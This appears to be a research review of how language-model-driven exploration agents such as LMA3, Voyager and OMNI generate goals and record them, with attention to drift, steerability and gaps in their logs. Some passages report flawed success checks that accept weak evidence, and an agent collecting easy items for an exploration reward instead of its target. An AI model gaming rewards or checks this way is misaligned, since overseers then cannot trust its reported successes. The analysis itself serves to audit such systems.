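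If such a curve showed drift, its causes would be unusually easy to narrow down. Codex received only the current caption, with no record of earlier episodes, and the cache returned the same reply whenever a caption came up again. Because the goal generator stayed fixed, any changes in the suggestions must have come from the situations the agent got into or from the deletion step.

Later systems kept more useful records. Liu and colleagues calculate a separate reward for each goal, so they don't need to work out which goal earned a reward. Qi and colleagues plot the priority that a language model assigns to each goal during training, updated every two million steps. The plot shows a mix of goals over time, but the priorities are what the system recommended, not what the agent tried.

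### How LMA3 works

ELLM can only reward goals that a captioner can describe in a single step. "Cook two red ingredients" takes several steps, so no single action matches it. LMA3 avoids this problem by giving the language model a record of the whole episode.

The agent acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It has 25 steps per episode and chooses from about 30 to 50 actions at each step. The kitchen is the same in every episode, and the same actions always have the same results.

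ChatGPT, in its GPT-3.5 version, plays three roles:

- **The relabeller** reads what happened in the episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one.
- **The reward function** reads the same episode and checks whether the agent reached its intended goal, the subgoals on the way to it, and each goal on the relabeller's list.
- **The goal generator** reads the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached. It then proposes a new goal and breaks it down into two to four subgoals from the list.

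For example, the goal generator proposed serving a meal of a fried yellow potato and a roasted red apple on a dining chair. Its subgoals were to fry the potato, cook the apple in the oven, and put both on the chair.

The agent begins without the goal generator. In the first episode it acts at random, which gives the relabeller something to describe. For the next 4,000 episodes it picks evenly from the goals it has already discovered, so that it masters simple goals before combining them.

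The agent picks evenly among goals but treats "pick up the apple" and "grab the apple" as separate ones, so a skill that the relabeller has described in ten ways gets ten times as many chances as a skill with one description. The relabeller's wording can therefore change the mix of attempted goals even before the goal generator has proposed any.

The agent learns by keeping a dictionary that pairs each goal with the shortest sequence of actions known to reach it. To pursue a new goal, it runs the sequences for the subgoals one after another, sometimes cutting the last one short, and then takes random actions for the rest of the episode.

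### How many goals, and how varied

LMA3 discovered around 9,000 differently worded goals over 10,000 episodes in a small kitchen, including "slice a yellow potato", "refrigerate the yellow apple", "waste food" and "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish". Many of these goals may describe the same behaviour in different words.

Colas and colleagues therefore also measured diversity with Hill numbers, which ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places. They grouped goals by the stem of their first word, usually a verb, and treated each stem as a species. If *pₛ* is the share of goals with stem *s*, then

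*D^q* = (Σ *pₛ^q*)^(1/(1−*q*)).

With *q* = 0, this is the number of stems. As *q* approaches 1, it measures how evenly the goals are spread among them. Suppose an archive has 97 goals that begin with "cook" and one each that begin with "open", "slice" and "hide". The value is 4 with *q* = 0, but falls to about 1.2 as *q* approaches 1. If each stem had 25 goals, both values would be 4.

By these measures, LMA3's goals were more varied than those of the simpler versions that Colas and colleagues tested, with five runs for each version. Making ChatGPT reason step by step had a large effect, while adding the goal generator after the first 4,000 episodes gave a slight boost. LMA3 also found more goals that no other run in the study had found.

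The published diversity curves are the paper's closest thing to a record of change over time, but they are poor evidence about drift. If a hypothetical archive changed from 97 "cook" goals and one "open" goal to 97 "open" goals and one "cook" goal, its diversity would stay the same. To measure drift, researchers would need the share of goals with each stem at different times.

The curves also cover goals that the agent supposedly achieved, which were very different from those the goal generator proposed. Colas and colleagues found that nearly all the proposed goals were recipes that varied only in their ingredients or in qualities such as being colourful.

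The LMA3 paper attributes the goal generator's focus on cooking to the narrow environment, since there is little else to do in a kitchen. This can't be the whole explanation, because the relabeller described a wide range of behaviour in the same kitchen, including tidying up and wasting food. The goal generator's prompt, which asks for something "new, interesting, or creative", may have pushed ChatGPT towards elaborate meals, or ChatGPT may associate kitchens with recipes. Running the same goal generator in a different room would help to separate these causes.

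### The 69 goals that people chose

To check whether LMA3 learned anything people would care about, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 goals of their own, such as "open the fridge" and "slice the red apple", and did not give them to LMA3 during training. For comparison, they trained another agent on these goals, using a hand-written program that detected every success.

LMA3 learned to reach a large share of the 69 goals under its own labels. The researchers then used the hand-written program to search the action sequences it had already saved, without any more practice. The success rates rose to nearly 100%:

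| Version of the agent | Success after relabelling |
|---|---|
| Full LMA3 | 98% |
| Without human tips | 99% |
| Without human tips or the goal generator | 98% |
| Without human tips or step-by-step reasoning | 96% |
| Trained on the 69 goals | 100% |

The agent had therefore already done nearly everything on the list, but the relabeller had sometimes described other things from the same episode instead. So a goal's absence from the archive is weak evidence that the agent couldn't reach it.

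Most goals on this list are easy, so they can't show much difference between the versions. The hardest was to follow the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook, which required several ingredients and steps. Two of the five full LMA3 runs completed it, as did three of the five runs without human tips.

### Errors in the records

Colas and colleagues tested the reward function on 100 episodes that people had labelled. It rejected 9% of real successes and accepted 9% of real failures.

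The number of false entries this creates depends on how often the agent really succeeds. If the relabeller lists 100 goals and 90 are genuine, the reward function would accept about 82 genuine goals and one false one, so the archive would be very reliable. If the agent instead attempts 100 difficult recipes and completes five, the reward function would accept about five real successes and nine false ones, so most of the recorded successes would be wrong.

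The paper gives no separate error rate for the relabeller, so readers cannot tell which of these invented cases is closer to the truth. The two checks also may not be very independent, since the same model performs both and could misread an episode the same way twice. The published success rates on discovered goals have the same weakness, because they rely on ChatGPT's own judgments.

Mistakes about timing matter too, because the agent saves its actions up to the step at which it supposedly reached the goal. The relabeller's prompt contains such a mistake in one of its worked examples. The player picks up a potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85, but the answer given for cutting the potato is step 84. If the relabeller copied this error, the agent would save a sequence that ends just before the cut.

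The rule of keeping the shortest sequence could make this worse. If the reward function wrongly accepts a sequence that stops too early, that sequence replaces the correct one because it is shorter, and it stays until an even shorter one is accepted.

Researchers can check every entry in LMA3's dictionary by replaying its saved sequence, because the kitchen always starts in the same state and responds in the same way. This makes the dictionary easier to check than most archives, since researchers don't need to have saved the original episode.

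The dictionary alone isn't enough to reconstruct the history of a run. As described in the paper, it has no dates, failed attempts or record of what the agent intended, and when the agent finds a shorter sequence, the old one is lost. It also doesn't show why the goal generator proposed a particular goal. For that, researchers would need to know which 60 goals the model was given, because by the end of a run a list of 60 would cover less than 1% of the archive.

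Saving all of this would have taken little storage. The experiments made about 550,000 calls to ChatGPT, each about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) long, at a total cost of roughly $4,400. The complete text would take up about nine gigabytes. Colas and colleagues promised to publish their code, but their paper doesn't mention publishing the archives or the exchanges with ChatGPT.

### Human tips as a steering experiment

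The relabeller's prompt includes two sample episodes with lists of the goals achieved in them. Colas and colleagues wrote two versions of these lists. The plain version has simple goals, such as "roast a white onion" and "open the trash can". The version with "human tips" describes the same episodes in more abstract or complicated ways, such as "slice and cook an orange ingredient", "open three containers" and "leave and come back to the kitchen". Colas and colleagues report 11 examples in each version, but the printed version with tips has ten.

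This is one of the earliest experiments on whether a small change in human guidance alters the goals of an agent driven by a language model. The rest of the system stayed the same, and each version had five runs.

The tips led the agents to discover a more varied set of goals, and the increase lasted. More of their goals combined several actions or objects, which Colas and colleagues measured by looking for "and", "two", "three" or "several times". More goals also used general words such as "container" or "vegetable" instead of naming particular objects, a small but statistically significant effect.

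So about ten lines of text influenced thousands of later goals. Exactly what changed is less clear, because the measure of abstraction counts some of the words used in the tips. For example, "Open three containers" contains both "three" and "container". A relabeller that only copied the style of its examples would score well, even with no general tendency towards abstract goals.

The version with tips has different examples and also much richer reasoning before each list. This reasoning includes praise for the player's "time-extended commitment" to a recipe and an explicit statement that mentioning consecutive steps is an interesting way to describe goals. The effect might come from this advice, from the examples, or from both. A version with the new examples and the old reasoning would have helped to separate them.

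The experiment also can't show how much the agent's behaviour changed. The tips went to the relabeller, which describes what the agent has already done, not to the goal generator. They could still affect behaviour indirectly, because new descriptions enter the archive, where the agent can choose them as goals and the goal generator can build new goals from them. But two agents could do the same things in the kitchen and end up with different archives, because one relabeller wrote "roast a white onion" and the other wrote "use the oven for the second time". The nearly identical results on the 69 goals suggest that basic skills, at least, did not change much.

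The tips asked for a different style of goal, but no version tried to steer the agents towards a particular subject, such as cleaning rather than cooking. The tips were also in place from the start of each run, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent with thousands of old goals in its archive would respond to new guidance.

Researchers could settle part of this by replaying the saved action sequences from both groups of agents and having a single relabeller describe them all with the same prompt. If the difference in goals disappeared, the tips had mainly changed the descriptions, but if it remained, they had changed what the agents learned to do.

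## Voyager's task lists and skill library (2023)

LMA3 saved fixed sequences of actions, which kept working because its kitchen never changed. Voyager, the agent that Wang and colleagues built around GPT-4, plays Minecraft, where every world has different terrain, so it saves short JavaScript programs instead. One program looks for water, walks up to it and fills a bucket.

### One cycle

Voyager generates goals using GPT-4 with a long prompt, a component Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum. The standing instruction is to "discover as many diverse things as possible". Further rules tell the model to propose one short task at a time, such as mining a certain number of blocks, and to avoid anything too hard. They also tell it to look for rare resources and better equipment, and to avoid building, placing, planting and trading. The program adds the agent's situation and its lists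 of completed and failed tasks to the prompt.

GPT-4 replies with some reasoning and a single task, which the agent attempts without any filtering step. Voyager's proposed, selected and attempted goals are therefore the same, which makes its records easier to interpret than those of ELLM or LMA3.

The rest of the cycle works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 writes general advice about the task. The program uses this advice to search the skill library and retrieves the five programs with the most similar descriptions.
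2. GPT-4 writes a new program, which may call the old ones, and the agent runs it.
3. The second instance of GPT-4, known as the critic, reads the task and the agent's situation after the attempt. It decides whether the agent succeeded and, if not, suggests what to change.
4. After a failure, GPT-4 rewrites the program using the critic's suggestions, any error messages and the messages that the program printed in the game. If four rounds pass without success, the task joins the failed list.
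5. After a success, the task joins the completed list. GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program in up to six sentences, and the program enters the skill library. A vector computed from the description, known as an embedding, allows later searches to find it.

The prompt also grows during a run. At first it covers only a few basic items from the inventory, the agent's equipment, its position and the blocks nearby. It adds nearby creatures after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, and the type of terrain after ten. After 15, it adds health, hunger, the time of day and some background questions and answers.

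The effects of this schedule could be mistaken for drift. An agent that starts hunting after its fifth completed task may do so only because the prompt has started to include information about animals. A fair test for drift would exclude everything before the fifteenth completed task.

### What the checkpoint keeps

Voyager writes its records to a checkpoint folder as it runs, so that a user can stop the agent and resume later. *Learned Skill Libraries*, a page in the project's code repository, shows the folder's layout. The main contents are:

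| Record | What it holds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | Each completed task, once | Dates and repeated successes |
| Failed tasks | Tasks that the agent has failed and not yet completed | Failures that later became successes |
| Question cache | Background questions about Minecraft, with GPT-3.5's answers | Which proposals each answer influenced |
| Event files | What happened in the game during each round of code | The critic's verdict |
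| Skill library | Programs and their descriptions | The original task, its date and the evidence of success |

There is also a file listing the chests that the agent has seen.

As of June 2026, Wang and colleagues' code removes repeats from the list of completed tasks and deletes a task from the failed list once the agent completes it. The two lists are therefore an incomplete history of the run.

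Suppose an agent fails to kill a spider, mines three iron ore, kills a spider on the second try, and then mines three iron ore again. The completed list would contain the iron task followed by the spider task, and the failed list would be empty. The lists would show the order of first successes but omit the early failure and the second iron task. Researchers couldn't use them to estimate competence, because they don't record how many times the agent tried each task.

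The event files are much more useful. The program saves one after each round, including failed rounds, along with the task the agent was attempting. When a user resumes a run, Voyager rebuilds its history of items, terrain and positions from these files. According to *Project structure of: MineDojo/Voyager*, an automatically generated summary of the code, the recorder sorts event timestamps, so the files very probably preserve timing as well as order.

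Voyager saves the events before the critic gives its verdict, but researchers can recover most verdicts. Voyager leaves a task before the fourth round only if the critic accepts the result, so a task with fewer than four rounds almost certainly counted as a success. A task with four rounds might have succeeded on the last one, and the task lists would usually show whether it did.

With a full set of event files, researchers could plot the mix of attempted goals over time. They would find it harder to explain a change in the mix, because the checkpoint has no folder for prompts or replies. The code holds these in memory during the run and chooses some of the information in each curriculum prompt at random, so nobody can reconstruct afterwards the exact prompt GPT-4 received when it proposed a task.

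The question cache makes up for a small part of this loss. When a new background question closely resembles an old one, the program reuses the old answer. A wrong answer about where to find diamonds could therefore influence proposals for the rest of the run, and researchers could still find it in the cache.

Failed programs mostly disappear too. GPT-4 is given the last failed program when it writes the next one, but Voyager's code adds only successful programs to the library. A new program replaces any old one with the same name in the active library, though the old file stays on disk. The paper includes a program called "smeltFiveRawIronV2", and the "V2" suggests that the agent had already saved a program for smelting iron.

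### What other people can download

MineDojo, the project that hosts the code, provides a skill library from a run called "trial1" that users can load into a new agent. The library contains each skill's name, code and description.

*Learned Skill Libraries* defines a learned library as the skill folder alone, without the task lists, question cache and event files, and says users should share that folder. This makes sense for people who want a more capable agent, but researchers would need the other files to study goals. From the skill folder alone, they can't tell what the agent failed at, how often it tried, or when it learned each skill.

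Voyager also saves event files when a user gives an agent a skill library and assigns it a task, such as crafting a diamond pickaxe. MineDojo advises users to keep these files in a separate folder. If someone reuses a folder, even a full checkpoint can be misleading, because goals that people assigned could be mixed with goals that the agent chose.

### Sixty-three items

Voyager's main result was finding 63 different items within 160 prompting iterations, or rounds of code generation. Wang and colleagues ran three trials, and the published lists contain 63, 58 and 67 items. For comparison, they adapted AutoGPT, a popular program that splits a large goal into smaller ones, to play Minecraft. It collected 11, 22 and 25 items.

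In the abstract of the 2023 preprint, Wang and colleagues report that Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many items as earlier agents. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they report 3.1 times as many. The published lists give averages of 62.7 and 19.3, a ratio of about 3.2, or 3.3 if the averages are rounded to 63 and 19. The lists don't yield 3.1, so the journal figure may come from a different count or from new runs.

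Thirty items appear in all three of Voyager's trials, including a shield and a complete set of iron armour. The shield and armour may reflect Voyager's instruction to upgrade its equipment. AutoGPT, which was instructed to get as many items as possible, made no armour, although it obtained iron in two of its trials. But AutoGPT was also a much weaker agent, so the comparison can't show whether the instruction made the difference.

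The terrain also mattered. Cactus, sandstone and bamboo appear only in the first trial, the only one in which the agent passed through a desert and a bamboo jungle.

The lists may include items the agent never set as goals. Diorite, andesite and granite, three common kinds of rock, appeared in every trial, and the agent probably picked them up while mining for something else. The lists also aren't in chronological order, so we can't tell from them whether the agent's interests changed.

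The other main result is how many iterations each agent needed to make its first tool of each kind. Averages cover the trials that succeeded, which means all three unless the table gives another number:

| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one trial) |
| Voyager without its skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |

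The figures for AutoGPT don't match its lists of items. It reportedly made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three trials, but the list for its first trial contains no tools. Wang and colleagues also report that it took 135 ± 103 iterations to make iron tools, but three numbers between 0 and 160 with an average of 135 can't have a standard deviation that large. Perhaps they let one run continue beyond 160 iterations for these figures, or used separate runs.

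This affects one of the paper's main claims, that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, because that number is 92 divided by 6. Voyager would very likely still be much faster, but the size of its lead may depend on one slow AutoGPT run. The event files from the AutoGPT trials, if anyone kept them, would show whether it does.

### What a saved skill shows

A program enters the skill library when the critic judges it successful. The critic can be wrong, so the library may include programs that failed and omit programs that worked.

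Wang and colleagues report that the critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. If this happens in all four rounds, Voyager adds no program to its library and puts the task on the failed list. The next curriculum prompt then describes the task to GPT-4 as too hard, which could make it less likely to propose spiders again. String appears on the item lists from all three trials, so those lists can preserve some evidence of a kill that the critic missed.

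False successes are harder to spot. The critic is shown the agent's state after the attempt but not before it, and several worked examples in its prompt encourage it to accept weak evidence. One treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the agent killed a zombie. Another says that an eating task has succeeded if the agent isn't hungry. An agent that was already full, or that still had rotten flesh from an earlier fight, could pass without doing anything, and the useless program would enter the library.

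The agent's death may not count against a program either. The agent respawns nearby with its inventory intact, so the critic could accept a program that collected iron and then walked the agent into lava.

The failed list is flawed too, because it mixes tasks that were beyond the agent with tasks that the critic misjudged and tasks that were impossible. For example, GPT-4 occasionally proposed making a "copper sword", which did not exist in the version of Minecraft that Voyager played, so failing to make one isn't evidence about the agent's skill. The impossible tasks are still useful for studying the goal generator because they can't have come from the game. GPT-4 presumably generalized from iron swords to copper ones.

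The skill library isn't a list of preferences either. If it contains no buildings, the prompt's rule against proposing them is enough to explain why. Wang and colleagues imposed this rule because the critic couldn't see the world and so couldn't check whether a building task had succeeded. The limits of the critic therefore restricted which goals the model could propose.

Many of the remaining tasks are steps toward other tasks. To make an iron pickaxe, an agent needs wood, a crafting table, stone, a furnace and iron ore, and it may save a program for each, so five skills could come from one goal. The library also doesn't show how often the agent returned to a task it had already completed, which might be better evidence of a preference.

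A saved program also doesn't show that the agent can do the task now. One program printed in the paper is meant to turn logs into planks. It checks the inventory for a log and, if there isn't one, mines one. But it doesn't check the inventory again, so it doesn't identify which kind of log it mined, and it tries to craft planks without a valid name. The program therefore works only if the agent already has a log. It presumably entered the library after a test in which the agent had one.

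This problem would not be visible in the library. Entries don't include a success rate or a count of uses, though some later skill stores do count uses. A skill that later fails stays in the library unless the agent happens to save a new program with the same name.

A missing skill is equally weak evidence that the agent can't do something. Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and assigned it four new tasks: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. With three attempts at each and a limit of 50 iterations, the results were:

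| Agent | Successful attempts | Average iterations, by task |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 12 of 12 | 18 to 21 |
| Voyager without its skill library | 11 of 12 | 26 to 36 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 4 of 12 | 30 to 39 |
| AutoGPT | 0 of 12 | – |

The library made Voyager faster, but GPT-4 could write from scratch nearly every program the agent needed. Much of the agent's competence is therefore in the language model and doesn't appear in a list of skills. With the same library, AutoGPT succeeded in a third of its attempts and Voyager in all of them, so the value of a saved program also depends on the agent that uses it.

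### Replacing the curriculum and the critic

Wang and colleagues tested the importance of each component by removing or replacing it. When they replaced the curriculum with one that picked tasks at random, the number of items the agent obtained fell by 93%, to four or five. The tasks were drawn from 101 items that Voyager had obtained before, so all of them were possible, but most were out of reach when the agent tried them. For example, it might have to make a compass before it had found any iron.

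Full control over the attempted goals led to few achievements, as it did when Forestier and colleagues made their robot practise only with the ball. The 93% drop shows that GPT-4 was good at choosing feasible tasks. It doesn't show how much of the choice came from GPT-4's own tendencies, because any competent guide to Minecraft would suggest wood before iron.

A fixed curriculum written by people also did worse than GPT-4's, but it had only ten steps, starting with three logs and ending with a diamond. An agent following a direct route to one item will naturally collect fewer kinds of item than an agent told to find as many as possible. A fairer test would have compared how reliably the two agents found diamonds.

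Removing the critic reduced the number of items by 73%, to about 17. Wang and colleagues conclude that the critic is the most important source of feedback, since it decides when the agent should move on. But without the critic, the agent had to use all four rounds on every task, even if the first program worked. It could attempt only 40 tasks in 160 iterations, while the full agent could in principle attempt 160, so some of the drop must come from wasted rounds.

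The result is good evidence that the critic is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the critic is right. A critic that was wrong in 10% of cases could still save the agent a lot of time while adding many bad entries to the library.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with the June version and found roughly the same performance. They compared the number of items the agents found, not the tasks they proposed, so two goal generators could perform equally well even if one proposed more fishing tasks and the other more fighting tasks.

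### People as critic and curriculum

Voyager's normal runs excluded building, but Wang and colleagues showed that it could build with human help. A person either took the place of the critic, looking at the unfinished structure and explaining what was wrong with it, or took the place of the curriculum, dividing the project into small steps. With this help, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a frame of dark stone that leads to another part of the game.

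These demonstrations are weak evidence of steerability. When a person acts as the curriculum, they replace the goal generator, so the agent's goals change by definition. The demonstration does show that Voyager can carry out goals people give it, but the four tasks in the new world are better evidence of that because they come with success rates. A person who acts as the critic influences how the agent pursues a goal more than which goal it pursues.

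The paper includes pictures of the structures at several stages, but it doesn't report how many corrections people made, how many attempts failed, what happened without help, or what the agent did after people stopped helping. If GPT-4 had gone back to choosing tasks and started to propose walls and roofs, that would have been a sign that the help had a lasting influence, although the rule against building would have discouraged such proposals.

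The demonstrations help explain why the skill library has no skills for constructing buildings. The agent could build when someone was able to check the result, so the gap came more from the rules and a critic that could not see than from a lack of ability.

### VoyagerVision

Smyth and Suglia (2025) removed the restriction in *VoyagerVision* by replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and giving the curriculum, the critic and the program writer a screenshot of the agent's view. The program also saves the screenshots, so people can look at a structure later and check the critic's verdict.

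Smyth and Suglia then rewrote the curriculum prompt, changing the agent's ultimate goal from discovering as many diverse things as possible to building them. They deleted the rules against building and told the agent to carry at least 16 blocks of dirt as scaffolding. They also changed the example task from obtaining a log to making a pole of planks three blocks high.

To test the critic, they assigned the agent five structures and had it attempt each one ten times, half in flat worlds and half in ordinary ones:

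| Structure | Successes according to the critic | Successes after a human check |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 of 10 | 7 |
| Wall | 2 of 10 | 2 |
| Stairs | 6 of 10 | 6 |
| Nether portal | 1 of 10 | 1 |
| Pyramid | 4 of 10 | 2 |
| Total | 20 of 50 | 18 |

Two of the 20 recorded successes were false. Both were pyramids, so half of the recorded pyramid successes were false. The sample is small, but the critic's errors seem to depend on the task. If an agent moved from poles to more ambitious pyramids during a run, false successes would become more common, and its recorded success rate would increasingly overstate its ability.

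When the agent chose its own tasks, it completed an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 iterations, over 12 runs. It succeeded at 39% of the building tasks it attempted. Most of the structures were fairly simple and resembled those in the test. As with ELLM, the example in the prompt may have had an influence, since the prompt given to GPT-4o described a wooden pole.

Smyth and Suglia's experiment is the best evidence that rewriting Voyager's instructions changes its goals. They made the changes in stages, which helps to separate the causes. They first ran GPT-4o with nearly the original prompts, then added screenshots. The prompts in both stages still banned building, so the new model and the screenshots probably can't explain the move to building by themselves.

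Swapping the model had its own effect. Even with a new rule telling it to make a crafting table early on, the agent needed 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe with GPT-4o, compared with six for the original, and it made an iron pickaxe within 30 iterations in only two of three runs. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the original prompts suited GPT-4 better.

The evidence doesn't show how steerable the agent is, because Smyth and Suglia don't report what share of its tasks involved building before or after the change. The published averages also wouldn't reveal side effects, such as the agent no longer hunting. Smyth and Suglia rewrote the prompts for the critic and the program writer at the same time. This should have had little direct effect on which tasks GPT-4o proposed, but it would have changed which tasks succeeded, and GPT-4o reads the lists of completed and failed tasks before proposing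 the next one.

As with LMA3's tips, the new instructions were in place from the start of each run, so the effect of changing them midway is unknown. Researchers could test this fairly easily with Voyager's checkpoints by stopping an agent halfway through a run, making two copies, and resuming one with the old instructions and the other with the new ones. They would also have to copy the Minecraft world, which the checkpoint doesn't include.

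## OMNI's success rates and sampling weights (2023)

Voyager's lists show which tasks the agent completed, but not how reliably it could complete them. *OMNI* ("Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness"; Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) measures reliability at regular intervals and uses the results to decide what the agent practises next. It uses a formula that favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, together with a language model that judges which tasks are interesting.

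The formula comes from an earlier OpenAI paper, *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent in Minecraft to collect whichever item the program specified.

### From success rates to learning progress

From time to time, the program tests the agent on each task and notes its success rate *p*. It then makes five calculations for each task:

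1. **Normalise.** If random actions succeed at a rate *r*, the normalised rate is *q* = (*p* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). This is 0 for an agent that does no better than chance and 1 for an agent that always succeeds. Zhang and colleagues added this step.
2. **Update a fast average.** The new value is *F* = 0.1*q* + 0.9*F*_old.
3. **Update a slow average.** The new value is *S* = 0.1*F* + 0.9*S*_old. Because it averages the fast average, it lags further behind.
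4. **Reweight both averages** with *f*(*x*) = 0.9*x* / (*x* + 0.1(1 − 2*x*)), which magnifies differences between low success rates and shrinks differences between high ones.
5. **Take the absolute difference.** Learning progress is |*f*(*F*) − *f*(*S*)|.

The table shows two invented tasks at which random actions succeed 20% of the time. It normalises the averages directly, which gives the same numbers.

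| | Drink water (improving) | Place stone (deteriorating) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow average, raw | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Fast average, raw | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Slow average, normalised | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Fast average, normalised | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Slow average, reweighted | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Fast average, reweighted | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Fast minus slow | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Absolute learning progress | 0.10 | 0.10 |

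One task's success rate is rising and the other's is falling, but both tasks have the same learning progress, so the agent will practise them equally. The success curves show which skill the agent is losing, which a log of learning progress alone can't.

Normalisation matters because the reweighting is uneven. Suppose random actions succeed at a task half the time, and the agent's slow and fast average success rates are 0.5 and 0.6. Learning progress would be 0.03 without normalisation. Normalising changes the averages to 0 and 0.2, which raises learning progress to 0.69.

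The reweighting also makes learning progress rise much more slowly when an agent forgets a task than when it learns one. If an agent masters a task it always failed, so that *q* goes from 0 to 1 and stays there, learning progress is 0.42 at the first test and peaks at the second. If the agent completely loses a skill it had mastered, learning progress is 0.01 at the first test and takes about 30 tests to peak. The rise is slower after forgetting because both averages start near 1, where the formula shrinks differences.

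Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024) tested the agent every 819,200 steps when they reproduced OMNI in *Syllabus*. At that interval, 30 tests take about 25 million steps, a quarter of an OMNI run. The agent would probably start relearning the skill well before the peak, as it practised the task more. But a plot of what the agent practised would still show the loss much later than a plot of its success rate.

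Luck can also affect the measure. Sullivan and colleagues gave the agent four attempts at each task per test. If an agent has always failed a task that random actions never achieve, one lucky success in four produces learning progress of 0.17, higher than the value for either task in the table.

Finally, the program turns learning progress into sampling weights. It calculates how far each task's progress is above or below the average for all tasks, then applies a curve that gives a high weight only to tasks well above the average. Because the weights are relative, an agent may stop practising a task when it starts to improve faster at others, even if its ability at the first task hasn't changed.

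### What happens without the absolute value

Kanitscheider and colleagues compared this formula with a version that ignored falling success rates. Their agent could be asked for any of 107 items, and they counted an item as discovered if the agent obtained it more than 5% of the time when asked. The agent discovered 82 items when the formula counted falling success rates and 79 when it ignored them.

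The totals are close, but the second agent repeatedly forgot and relearned a large fraction of its items. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain the cycle using saplings as an example. When the agent gets better at finding saplings, the program assigns them more often, so the agent spends more time on the surface. It then improves at other surface items, which the program also starts to assign, while its mining skills decay. The absolute measure interrupts this cycle because it also increases practice on skills that are getting worse.

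This is a clear case of goal-distribution drift with a known cause. The mix of goals moved towards the surface because practice affected the agent's competence, which in turn affected what it practised. This happened without a language model or any change to the agent's instructions.

The evidence is unusually good because Kanitscheider and colleagues published two sets of heatmaps. One shows the agent's success at each item over time, and the other shows how often the program selected that item. The second set alone would show that the program selected surface items more often over time, but not that the agent lost its mining skills.

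OMNI ran each version only once, since a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, although it reports that runs varied little. The gain from learning progress was also smaller than it first appears, because the uniform-sampling agent had no extra reward for exploring. Uniform sampling, in which every item is equally likely, discovered only 17 items without that reward and about 70 with the same kind of reward as the learning-progress agents.

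The agent could earn the exploration reward by collecting items unrelated to its current target, and in one version it could do better by gathering easy items than by pursuing a hard target. The heatmaps therefore record selected goals, which the agent did not always attempt.

### The interestingness filter

Learning progress can't distinguish a new skill from a trivial variation on an old one. An agent that is improving at collecting eight pieces of coal will keep practising it, even if it has never made a pickaxe. OMNI therefore uses a language model, GPT-3 in the Crafter experiments, as an interestingness model.

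According to the project page for *OMNI* (2024), the prompt describes the environment and states the aim of learning "as many interestingly different skills as possible". It also includes the tasks the agent already does well, the tasks to judge, and examples of how to choose interesting tasks.

The program goes through the tasks in descending order of success rate. It adds the first task to the interesting set without querying GPT-3, then uses GPT-3 to label which other tasks are still interesting given what the agent can do. This rule could occasionally favour the wrong version of a task. If "collect two wood" happened to have the highest measured success rate, it would count as interesting, and GPT-3 might then label "collect wood" uninteresting because it is so similar.

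OMNI multiplies a task's sampling weight by 0.001 if GPT-3 judges the task boring. Suppose ten tasks have equal weights and GPT-3 judges nine of them boring. The interesting task's chance of selection rises from 10% to about 99.1%, and each boring task's chance falls from 10% to about 0.1%.

The program still tests the agent on tasks that the filter marks as boring, so OMNI's success rates include tasks that the agent almost never practises. Voyager, by contrast, keeps no record of the agent's ability at tasks that GPT-4 didn't propose.

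The verdicts can change during a run even though the model and the prompt wording stay the same, because the list of things the agent does well changes. To explain why the selected goals shifted, researchers need dated records of the success rates, the verdicts and the final sampling weights.

Zhang and colleagues released the code for training, testing and plotting in Crafter, along with processed copies of GPT-3's responses, but the repository's guide lists no logs of the original runs. Other researchers can rerun the experiment and save any data they want, but they can't use the released files to find out when an agent in the original experiment forgot a skill.

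### Learning 82 tasks in Crafter

The main experiment used Crafter, the game in which Du and colleagues tested ELLM. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a fixed list of 1,128 tasks:

- 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe;
- 90 boring tasks that repeat these, such as collecting eight pieces of coal;
- 1,023 extremely hard tasks.

They trained ten agents with each method for 100 million steps:

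| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 |
| Learning progress alone | 55 |
| Learning progress and the interestingness filter (OMNI) | 82 |

The experimenters labeled only 15 tasks on the list as interesting, so at least 67 of the 82 that OMNI's agents learned were tasks they considered boring. GPT-3 may have failed to filter out some of these, but more likely, agents that had learned to collect one piece of coal could also collect several with little extra practice. A list of achieved goals would suggest that OMNI's agents spent most of their time on repetitive tasks, even though the filter was meant to prevent this.

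Zhang and colleagues assumed the agents couldn't do the 1,023 hard tasks, so they assigned each a success rate of zero instead of measuring it. A flat line for one of these tasks is therefore part of the experiment's design and not a finding about the agent. By contrast, Kanitscheider and colleagues measured their agent's failure to collect six items on the Minecraft target list that happened to be impossible to obtain.

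The assumption puts uniform sampling at a considerable disadvantage. The hard tasks take up about 91% of its practice. Their learning progress is always exactly zero, so the other two methods can ignore them almost from the start. Real hard tasks would be more difficult to ignore, because lucky successes and errors in the success detector would occasionally make them look learnable. Some would also become possible as the agent improved.

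The comparison between OMNI and learning progress alone is fairer, because both methods can avoid the hard tasks. Sullivan and colleagues got matching results for both methods in Crafter, using their own implementation and a list with 1,024 hard tasks. They also published their code and run data, so their replication is a better source than the original repository for some questions.

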